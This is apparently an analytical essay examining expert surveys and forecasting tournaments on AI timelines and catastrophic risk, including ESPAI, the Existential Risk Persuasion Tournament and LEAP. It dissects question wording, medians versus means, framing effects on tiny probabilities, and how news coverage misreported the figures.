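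The published medians show that the 51% on the loss-of-control question includes people who answered exactly 10%. If 51% of respondents had given more than 10%, the median would also have been above 10%, but it was exactly 10%. A chart in the appendix also labels the shares "10% or higher". News stories about "half of researchers" therefore need the words "at least 10%". The share who gave more than 10% must be smaller, and the public data would show by how much.

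One appendix table that uses "greater than 10%" must contain a mistake. It reports that 71% of people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of people who had thought little about them. But another table gives a median of 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group were above 10%. The percentages also imply that the two groups contain about 1,000 people above 10%. That is nearly all of the 38% of the full sample who were above 10%, which would leave almost nobody among the roughly 970 other respondents. The medians from the direct questions, 9% for people who had thought more and 5% for people who had thought less, are a safer guide.

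### A falling mean and a steady median

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016.

A journalist could accurately write that researchers' estimate of the risk had not changed since 2016, or that it had fallen by about a third in a year. In 2022, the median would have risen to 10% if another two or three in every hundred respondents had answered 10% or more. In 2023, that would have taken about twelve more in every hundred.

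The drop in the share is too large to be due to chance, given the sample sizes. A change in who answered could explain some of it, though the four added venues probably matter little. Only 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023, so the 2022 mean may leave out more of the people who lost interest.

### The same question in 2019

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked the five-outcome question to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that ESPAI used in 2016 and 2022. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, based on 373 answers.

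The statistic was the same as in ESPAI, and the wording and population were nearly the same. Most respondents read a definition of HLMI that is somewhat easier to meet, in which machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their overall outlook did not differ significantly from that of respondents who read the original definition.

The median fell from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019, but the average outlook did not change significantly. When the team scored the outcomes, with "on balance good" as 1 and neutral as 0, the average was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019. A modest shift among people near the middle can move the median from 5% to 2%, or from 5% to 10%. The difference between 2019 and 2023 is harder to dismiss. A median of 2% means that fewer than half of the 2019 respondents gave 5% or more, compared with 58% in 2023, and samples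 of this size would rarely produce such a gap by chance. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which may have changed people's minds.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated ESPAI's timing questions and got a 50% date of 2060. They combined the forecasts by taking the median, across respondents, of each of the two numbers that define a person's gamma curve. This produced a steeper combined curve than ESPAI's mean but almost the same 50% date. People who named years again expected HLMI sooner than people who gave probabilities. The paper describes the forecasts of those who named years as 57% shorter, but the correct figure is about 43%, because the 57% comes from treating a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. The team also warns that the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in its analysis.

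### Experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Williams, who wrote a summary with the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They estimated many risks to humanity, exchanged arguments, and could earn money for persuading others. Grace and colleagues quote the tournament's medians for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

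| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

Everyone answered the same question, and the analysts used the same statistic for each group, so the differences must come from who was in each group or from chance. The AI experts' interval is very wide because their group had only about thirty people.

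Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views, so unfamiliarity with the danger does not fully explain the superforecasters' lower numbers. Recruitment may explain more. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which gives a lot of attention to existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

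Participants also predicted one another's forecasts. The organizers used how well they did this as a substitute for accuracy, since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for many years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the best and worst fifths of each group on this measure. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the best fifth of superforecasters gave 0.4% and the worst fifth gave 7%. Among experts, the best fifth gave 1.1% and the worst fifth gave 32%.

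This could mean that people who understand both sides of the argument tend to worry less. It could also result from the task itself, because people often assume that others think as they do. The median superforecaster put this risk at 1%. If two people make this assumption, the one who believes 1% will predict superforecasters much better than the one who believes 30%, even if neither understands anyone's arguments.

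### From 9% to 0.38%

The 9% extinction risk reported for AI researchers is about 24 times the 0.38% reported for superforecasters. Comparing estimates that differ in only one or two ways shows how much of that gap comes from who was asked.

| Figure | Result | What differs from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, extremely bad outcome, mean | 9% | |
| The same answers, median | 5% | Statistic |
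| ESPAI 2023, extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, median | 5% | Wording |
| Tournament's AI experts, extinction by 2100, median | 3% | Wording, people and setting |
| Tournament's superforecasters, same question, median | 0.38% | People |

The change of statistic accounts for a factor of 1.8, and the last change of respondents for a factor of about 8. The step from 5% to 3% is the hardest to interpret. ESPAI's question also covers severe and permanent disempowerment, while the tournament asked only about extinction. ESPAI respondents spent minutes on the survey, while tournament participants spent months. The tournament also recruited its AI experts for a forecasting contest, whereas ESPAI surveyed a broad sample of published researchers. Still, the confidence interval for the tournament experts includes 5%, so there may be no real difference.

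Vasco Grilo notes, in a comment on the institute's later plans, that the tournament's definition of extinction required the world's population to fall to about 5,000, a loss of 99.99994%. Grilo suspects that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, which are far more likely. If so, even the superforecasters' low figure may be too high for the question they were asked.

### Five percent or 1 in 15 million

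Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, and tested two ways of asking about human extinction by 2100. When respondents were asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When respondents were given examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median answer was 1 in 15 million.

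The first median is 750,000 times as large as the second. These figures are for extinction from any cause, but Grace and colleagues also cite a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude for risks from AI. No other design choice in these surveys has nearly as large an effect.

The experiment can't show whether the odds format or the examples caused the drop, because it changed both at once. In comments under the institute's announcement, one reader expected the examples to matter more, because they suggest that the answer belongs among very rare events. Another blamed the format, since people usually see percentages in close elections and odds in lotteries. Readers also discussed a test that would pair percentages with rare events, and odds with common ones such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2) or a person dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the examples caused the drop, people shown rare events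 should give low answers even in percentages.

Simple confusion may also contribute. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers sometimes think a 1 in 700 chance is greater than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who made this mistake when filling in "1 in X" would enter a larger number to express greater fear. But this can hardly explain a median of 1 in 15 million, because half of the respondents would have had to enter numbers at least that large.

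### Do researchers mean 5% when they write 5%?

If the same thing happens with AI researchers, ESPAI's median might depend mainly on asking for percentages. Grace gives several reasons to doubt this in the FAQ. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number should write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or other high answers, and it would be strange if those were failed attempts at tiny numbers too. As of October 2025, Grace knew of no other case of such a large effect. Grace also says the lower answers might be no more reliable than the usual ones. People who have thought about AI risk for longer should have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates, but in ESPAI their estimates are similar or somewhat higher.

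The first argument counts against rounding, but the graduates in the experiment may not have had any number in mind. Their median was also 5% when they answered in percentages, yet the other version produced 1 in 15 million. A person who thinks extinction is "possible but very unlikely" could write 5% on a scale from 0 to 100, and 1 in 15 million after reading about lightning. In that case, neither answer reveals a hidden true belief. The argument from longer thought is also limited, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to keep thinking about it.

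Grace's point about reliability is stronger. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a tiny estimate of a catastrophic risk is suspect when the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it is larger than the estimate itself. Suppose a respondent's argument that extinction is practically impossible has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1% if it is. That possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 150 times the odds version's median answer of 1 in 15 million. Few college graduates can have had an argument good enough to support an estimate that low.

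An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The superforecasters' answers offer some support for this. Their estimates for AI in the tournament's standard format differed by a factor of about 100 billion, so at least some of them could express tiny chances in that format.

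Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the experts' answers ten-thousandfold and the superforecasters' only a thousandfold, the 3% and 0.38% would become about 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 260,000, and the eightfold gap between the groups would almost disappear.

In late 2025, a LEAP author responded to a critic who had cited the experiment as proof that wording can distort a survey. The author regards the result mainly as a problem of measuring very small probabilities, and uses "framing" mostly for how a question is phrased. The result is still a framing effect in the broad sense used for these surveys, but the distinction is useful because the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts near 50%, where people can easily adjust their answers up or down and rarely need a decimal point. The author also said that LEAP was running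 its own tests of framing.

### Measuring very small chances

Psychologists have known since at least Kahneman and Tversky (1979) that people handle small probabilities badly. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) writes that people usually treat a very small chance as zero, but treat it as much larger than it is when asked to think about it. A survey question about extinction asks them to do that, which might push their answers up.

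Morris says the institute could study the problem by checking whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves when they judge tiny chances, or by having them forecast events in simulated worlds where researchers know the true odds. It was also testing having forecasters judge whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, but a lightning example may be what moved the answers in the first place. A commenter suggested letting people choose a range first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. This avoids naming an event, although the list of ranges could still influence people, as the years printed in a timing question may.

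ESPAI could easily check answers by showing each one back to the respondent in another form. Someone who enters 5% could read "this is a 1 in 20 chance" and decide whether to change the answer. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving readers more than one format for a similar reason.

Until someone runs such a test on AI researchers, the mean may be safer than the median against this problem. Suppose the odds version changed every answer below 10% from the ten invented researchers to 1 in 15 million but left the four higher answers alone. The median would fall from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The mean would fall only from 9% to 7.5%, and the share at 10% or more would stay at 40%. The mean would fall sharply only if the odds version also lowered the high answers.

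## When the report describes a different question from the one asked

Readers usually see a survey result as a single sentence, so that sentence has to say what question the respondents answered. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) included a sentence that gave the right number but described a different question from the one respondents had answered.

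### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that surveys the same people about once a month for at least three years. In the first three waves, which began in June 2025, 339 experts completed at least one survey, including 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part.

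LEAP requires more of participants than ESPAI does. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and received about $167. Accurate forecasters can also win prizes based on proper scoring rules, which give people their best expected score when they report what they really believe.

The institute invited people whom policymakers might consult, such as highly cited scientists and staff at leading AI companies. About 7% of the experts on its lists completed a survey, roughly half ESPAI's rate. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered, while the share from top AI labs fell from 18% to 8%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these and other differences, and the main results hardly changed. Reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, but ESPAI's published dates have no such adjustment.

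Prizes for accuracy require an outcome that someone can check, such as electricity use, which official data can measure. No statistic will show in 2030 whether AI progress has been "rapid", so LEAP made its own panel the judge of that question.

### From a share of votes to a probability

Panelists read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, for example, no human freelance software engineer can outperform AI, and a single AI agent can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Panelists then forecast what percentage of the LEAP panel would say at the end of 2030 that each description best matched the real world. On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". LEAP normally reports medians, but it used averages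 here so that the three results add up to 100%.

The report said that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the world most closely matching the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised two objections to how the institute presented this result. Some passages didn't mention the closest match, so they seemed to give the chance that everything in the scenario would come true. The more serious objection was that the panelists had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. Bouchard compared it to an election forecast, where a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

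The institute quickly accepted the first objection but not the second. Bouchard then asked for help from titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the same forum, who raised the issue with the LEAP team. By early December the institute had corrected three passages. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

In a post about the error, titotal shows that the original report had mixed up three questions:

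| Question | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | The report's main text |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | A footnote, as titotal reads it |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | The survey |

These questions can have very different answers. Someone who is certain that the panel will split 28%, 49% and 23% should predict a 23% share for "rapid" but give it no chance of being the most common choice. That person could still put the probability of rapid progress at almost anything, because they may think the panel will be wrong.

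### What an answer of 23% could mean

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, the panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, the panelist still expects 20% to choose it, because some people will be easily impressed. The expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% ≈ 36%.

This panelist should therefore answer 36%, although the probability the report claimed to describe is 23%. Even if the panel had no bias toward "rapid" and 10% of its members were wrong whichever outcome occurred, the best answer would still be 28%.

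The best answer also depends on how LEAP awards its prizes. According to titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error, so a miss of 20 points is penalized four times as much as a miss of 10. An answer of 36% then has an expected penalty of about 868, compared with 1,039 for 23%. If LEAP scored by the size of the miss instead, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the share the panelist expects in the more likely case.

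The same reasoning works backward. If *a* is the answer, *r* is the share the panelist expects when progress is rapid, and *s* is the share expected when it isn't, then the panelist's probability of rapid progress is

p = (a − s) / (r − s).

Here is what an answer of 23% would imply under different beliefs about the panel.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Implied probability of rapid progress |
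|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 10% | 26% |

The original sentence would be correct for a panelist who expects the whole panel to agree on the right answer. For someone with the beliefs in the example above, the same 23% would mean a probability of 4%.

Few panelists are likely to have done this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what to forecast. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted on the forum that he had misread it, and titotal suspects that many others did too. So many people had misunderstood an earlier LEAP question, about AI in school lessons, that Murphy and colleagues dropped it.

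The institute could correct its description of the question, but not the answers. If most panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original sentence described their beliefs better than the corrected one does. The result is still some evidence that experts consider rapid progress less likely than not, since that holds in every row of the table, but it can't support a precise probability.

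### Why ask about the panel at all?

The institute's main defense is that it wants to learn who forecasts well. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so LEAP needs an agreed way to decide before it can score anyone's forecast, and a vote of the panel provides one.

Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, also argues that the panel's verdict may be worth more than one person's. Karger imagines a stubborn panelist named Bob who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens. In Karger's view, Bob's prediction of what the other experts will say is more useful than Bob's own opinion, and LEAP can reward Bob if the prediction is accurate. A commenter on titotal's post adds that survey designers often ask people about others because respondents may then be more honest.

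One number isn't enough to separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. As titotal points out, someone might predict that half the panel will choose "rapid" because they think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel to recognize it, or because they think the panel will answer at random.

LEAP could solve this by following titotal's suggestion and asking three questions: the probability of each scenario, the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would recognize rapid progress if it happened. The first answer would show what the expert believes, and the other two could be scored. Three short questions would add little to a survey that already has three pages of scenarios.

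Another survey of economists and AI specialists, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, used the same scenarios with a clearer question. It asked for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice, and told respondents to allow for uncertainty about both AI and the experts' disagreements. It still didn't directly ask what respondents themselves expected. The median expert gave "rapid" 10%. LEAP's panelists received a shortened version in February 2026, and their median was 20%. The two groups contained different mixes of people, but the medians for economists alone were also 10% and 20%.

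Karger also objected to calling the error important, because the report has five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence. That is fair, and titotal agrees that the mistake doesn't undermine the whole report. But only a handful of the report's 18 questions concern AI progress in general, and the institute had cited this one twice when it introduced the results.

### How slow is "slow"?

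Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. In the slow scenario, AI can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, but slowly and with occasional human help. Bouchard puts the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000, and worries that calling them "slow" makes faster progress seem normal.

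Bouchard's evidence is mostly about robots. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a reliable, general household robot around the middle of 2032. An analyst at Morgan Stanley, whom Bouchard considers an optimist, expected one around 2035. These comparisons are imperfect because the robot in the slow scenario can be clumsy and needs a consistent environment. The scenario also includes writing, software and customer service, where progress may be much faster.

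A LEAP author replied that panelists only have to choose the best match, so one who expects no progress at all can still choose "slow". The author also reported that some people thought the world had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Other readers of the same description thought it almost impossible within five years. Murphy and colleagues added to the confusion by summarizing the slow scenario as a plateau near current levels with few improvements, which is hard to reconcile with the robots in the description.

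The "best match" rule makes the question answerable, but the options may still influence the answers. Panelists may take the three scenarios as a hint about what is normal, as respondents did with the answer scales in the television study by Schwarz and colleagues. LEAP could test this by showing half the panel a fourth scenario, in which AI hardly improves after 2025. If the options have no influence, nearly all the new scenario's votes should come from "slow". If the forecasts for "rapid" also fell noticeably, the original range had probably raised them. The institute's posts on the April and June 2026 waves don't include results from LEAP's own framing tests.

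### An AGI date with an "if" attached

In the wave that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, LEAP panelists answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. They first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then said when they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

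The median expert gave an 80% chance. The median forecast for the date, assuming it happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Asking whether an event will happen, and separately when it will happen if it does, makes it easier to distinguish "late" from "never" than it is in ESPAI. But the date is easy to misquote by dropping the condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's own post, the heading above these results gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without the "if", although the text underneath includes it.

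That post also defines "AGI" in two ways. In the main text, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. A footnote instead requires it to beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. The footnote sets a higher performance standard, but a system that failed completely in one small occupation could still meet it. Panelists presumably read the detailed version, since the footnote looks like a rough paraphrase of it.

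Both versions leave out physical work, which HLMI and FAOL include. LEAP's date is also the date of a majority vote by the panel, which might recognize AGI some years late or declare it too early. The vote settles who decides, but the argument about scoring is weaker here than for the 2030 scenarios, because the institute has committed to running LEAP for at least three years and nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until long after that.

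The same wave included a simpler timing question. Panelists forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The median date by which forecasters saw a 50% chance of this was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. These dates don't assume that the event will happen, and a published benchmark will settle the forecasts instead of a vote.

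### Taking out the "if"

A conditional date covers only the futures in which AGI arrives. Someone might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving this century and, if it does arrive, a median date of about 2045. That person has no 50% date before 2100, because their probability stays at or below 10% until then.

To get the overall probability for a year, multiply the conditional probability by the chance that the event happens at all:

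P(by *t*) = P(before 2100) × P(by *t*, if before 2100).

With the medians from LEAP's experts, this gives:

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the unconditional probability by 2050 is 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between 50% and 75%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts the unconditional 50% date at about 2057 or 2058. A smooth curve that rises faster at first would put it perhaps a year earlier. The post gives no later quartile for superforecasters, but their unconditional 50% date must also be later than 2047.

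This calculation treats the group medians as one person's forecast, which they may not be. Suppose the panel had three members, each of whom put the 25% date 11 years before the 50% date and the 75% date 15 years after it.

| | Chance before 2100 | 50% date if it happens | Overall 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 95% | 2070 | about 2072 |
| Carla | 80% | 2040 | about 2047 |
| Dev | 40% | 2050 | none before 2100 |

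The median chance is 80%, the median conditional date is 2050, and the median quartiles are 2039 and 2065, as in LEAP. But the median of the overall dates is about 2072, which is Ben's date. If the person most confident that AGI will come also expected it soonest, and the least confident expected it latest, the median would return to 2057 or 2058. That pattern seems more likely in reality. The institute could settle this by calculating each panelist's overall date before taking the median.

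The correction matters when comparing surveys. ESPAI's 2047 isn't conditional on HLMI ever arriving, though it does assume that science continues without major disruption. It is therefore somewhat fairer to compare it with LEAP's corrected date of 2057 than with 2050, even though 2050 is closer. The ten-year gap still doesn't measure a difference of opinion, because the surveys also differ in their experts, definitions and ways of combining answers.

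Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes another complaint about a summary by the institute. It objects to calling superforecasters "bullish" about when AI would beat their score on a forecasting benchmark, and argues that the full LEAP report is more nuanced than the institute's blog post. Good Judgment has an interest in the subject because it maintains a list of superforecasters and promotes their work.

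### Forecasts for three possible worlds

LEAP still uses the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, now as conditions for other forecasts. In the June and July 2026 wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid by 2030, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Forecasts for American life expectancy in 2100 were 95 years under rapid progress and 85 under slow.

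Some questions can be asked without a scenario. In the preceding wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

Combining the scenario forecasts into a single forecast requires a probability for each scenario. The 23% for "rapid" from 2025 is a predicted share of votes, and the table of implied probabilities shows that it could correspond to a probability as low as 4%. Using 4% instead of 23% as the weight for "rapid", and adding the other 19 percentage points to "slow", would raise the expected number of deaths in 2050 by about 0.19 × 1.15 million, or 220,000, if the median forecasts are treated as averages.

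## Which number reaches the headlines, and why

ESPAI reports several dates and several risk figures, and most people who cite it have room for only one. The only count of which they choose is by Adamczewski, who checked the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for the automation of all tasks (HLMI) or all jobs (FAOL). Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

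The sample is tiny and informal, and Adamczewski calls the work a "brief investigation". Google Scholar doesn't list citing works at random, and two of the 20 entries look like versions of the same paper. Even if the seven were a random sample, up to about 40% of similar papers could give only the FAOL date. But if writers who cite only one date were equally likely to pick either, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all six picking HLMI. So the preference for HLMI is probably real, at least among academic papers from 2024, but nobody knows how strong it is.

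Most of the 20 articles didn't choose. Eleven gave no numbers from the survey, one gave forecasts for two narrow tasks, and one gave only the extinction risk. The papers closest to policy are mostly in this group. A paper on safety cases for advanced AI and another on the US government's readiness for AI emergencies gave no numbers, and the paper that gave only the extinction risk was about regulating technology.

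### Müller and Bostrom's 2040

Before ESPAI existed, writers were already repeating a single forecast year. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. The abstract of their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, gives a 50% chance of machine intelligence "around 2040-2050" and about a one-in-three chance that the consequences will be bad or extremely bad, although the groups differed on both.

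| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median 50% date | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 35% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 31% |

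Later papers often cited only the early end of the range. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give 2040, and so does *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The figure is correct for the whole sample, but people from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies, and every other group's median was 2048 or later. The 2017 paper itself criticizes the sample, noting that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts by citations and that the AGI group was the most eager to reply. Slate Star Codex, a popular blog, complained the same year that the survey had oversampled "experts at weird futurist conferences". Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted the conferences from which the first two groups were recruited, and they acknowledge that those respondents knew who was running the survey.

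The abstract also reports medians for its dates but adds two averages to get "one in three". For the most-cited authors, the same sum is about one in five. The 90% date of 2075 leaves out 28 people who ticked "never". Counting them as very late answers would have made the date later.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, doubted these results and polled 193 fellows of the main American AI association in 2016. Of the 80 who replied, about two thirds expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years and a quarter said it would never arrive. His article about the poll was headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity", although he had asked about timing, not danger.

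Some survey results don't reach the headlines because they aren't published. At a 2006 conference for the field's 50th anniversary, organizers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. The organizers didn't publish the answers, so Müller and Bostrom had to get them privately.

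### Forty-five years or 120

The abstract of the 2016 ESPAI paper gives both forecasts in one sentence: a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at all tasks in 45 years, and a 50% chance of it automating all jobs in 120 years. According to AI Impacts, the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, so a great many writers had to decide how to report the two forecasts.

Many news stories used the first half. HuffPost's *Will AI best all humans tasks by 2060?* focused on the earlier date, and Grace's list of coverage includes the headline "AI to Beat Humans in 2060, But Elon Musk Believes it Can by 2030". Musk had replied publicly to the 2060 date, which gave journalists a second reason to print it.

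Other articles gave both dates. The World Economic Forum's *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (2017) has the earlier event in its title, though its text puts that event at 2051, ten years too early. A month later, the World Economic Forum's *This is when a robot is going to take your job* (2017) gave the 120-year forecast for all jobs first. It included the 50% chance for tasks but omitted it for jobs, which made experts seem to believe that all jobs *would* be automated by then. Kingman, writing for the Intergenerational Foundation, a British think tank, used nearly the same sentence, with the forecasts in the same order. TechFunnel, a business technology site, opened its story with the 120-year forecast.

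A third group applied the date for tasks to jobs. KUOW's radio item *Companies are programming humans 'out of the equation'* said robots would perform "jobs" better than people by 2060, and InsideHook gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people in "nearly every job within 45 years". AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, which lists 23 articles and posts, describes a report by the website Tech Republic that gave AI a 50% chance of exceeding human ability at all jobs within 45 years and a 50% chance of automating all jobs within 122. That wording makes the 77-year gap look like the time employers would take to buy the machines, a delay that respondents had been instructed to ignore.

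Critics simplified the result too. *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post from Utrecht University, rejected the idea that AI would outperform humans at everything around 2060, and argued that computers of the present kind will never write good poems or show compassion. But the researchers had given only a 50% chance of AI reaching that level by then, so the survey result was compatible with the post's view.

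According to AI Impacts, the media usually described the 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome as low. The *Daily Mail* and the Finnish technology magazine *Tekniikan Maailma* considered it relatively good news.

### "Half of researchers"

Grace (2022) announced the second round in a blog post that began with the HLMI forecast, a 50% chance within 37 years. Grace acknowledged "biasedly" leaving out the answers about FAOL, which had been much later in 2016 and which the team hadn't yet analyzed for 2022. Anyone who relied on the post therefore had only the HLMI date for 2022. The post also described the HLMI timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only from 2061 to 2059.

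Grace first reported that the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, then that 48% of respondents put it at 10% or more, and then that 25% put it at zero.

The best-known use of the survey came the following March in a *New York Times* essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding an airplane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10% chance of a fatal crash. They then wrote that in a survey of over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies, half saw at least a 10% chance of "human extinction (or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment)" from future AI systems.

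The sentence combines the size of the whole survey with the answers to one question. The survey had 738 participants, but only the two direct questions about extinction mentioned disempowerment, and far fewer people received those. The first was about AI advances in general. Its median answer was 5%, so at most 74 of its 149 respondents can have given 10% or more. The second was about a failure to control AI, and about half of its 162 respondents gave 10% or more, so it is the more likely source. Harris gave the same statistic in a talk, quoted in BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, and included the words "from our inability to control AI", which the essay omits.

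"Half" is still a fair estimate for that question, give or take about eight percentage points, because the survey software chose the 162 respondents at random. The description of them is less accurate, because AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, whether or not they worked for a leading company, and only about one in six replied. The airplane comparison also depends on which answers one picks. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero, so Harari and colleagues could have written that a quarter of the engineers saw no chance of a crash.

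The claim lost more detail as it spread. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (2023) quoted it to South African readers in April, including the airplane comparison. BroBible's headline dropped the 10% threshold and reported only that half of researchers believe AI "could" cause extinction. Taken literally, half is probably too low, since three quarters of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above zero.

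*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superhuman AI, cites the 48% figure and matches it to the right question. It attributes the figure to a survey of 738 people, although 559 answered that question, and it calls the respondents conference attendees instead of authors. By the time the book came out, the 2023 round had put the same share at 38%.

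### The same 5%, now as bad news

The median risk was 5% again in the 2023 results, published in January 2024. This time it made headlines, including Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* and Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. A reporter asked Grace whether the number was good or bad news, and IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) quoted her answer: "I think it's totally bad news."

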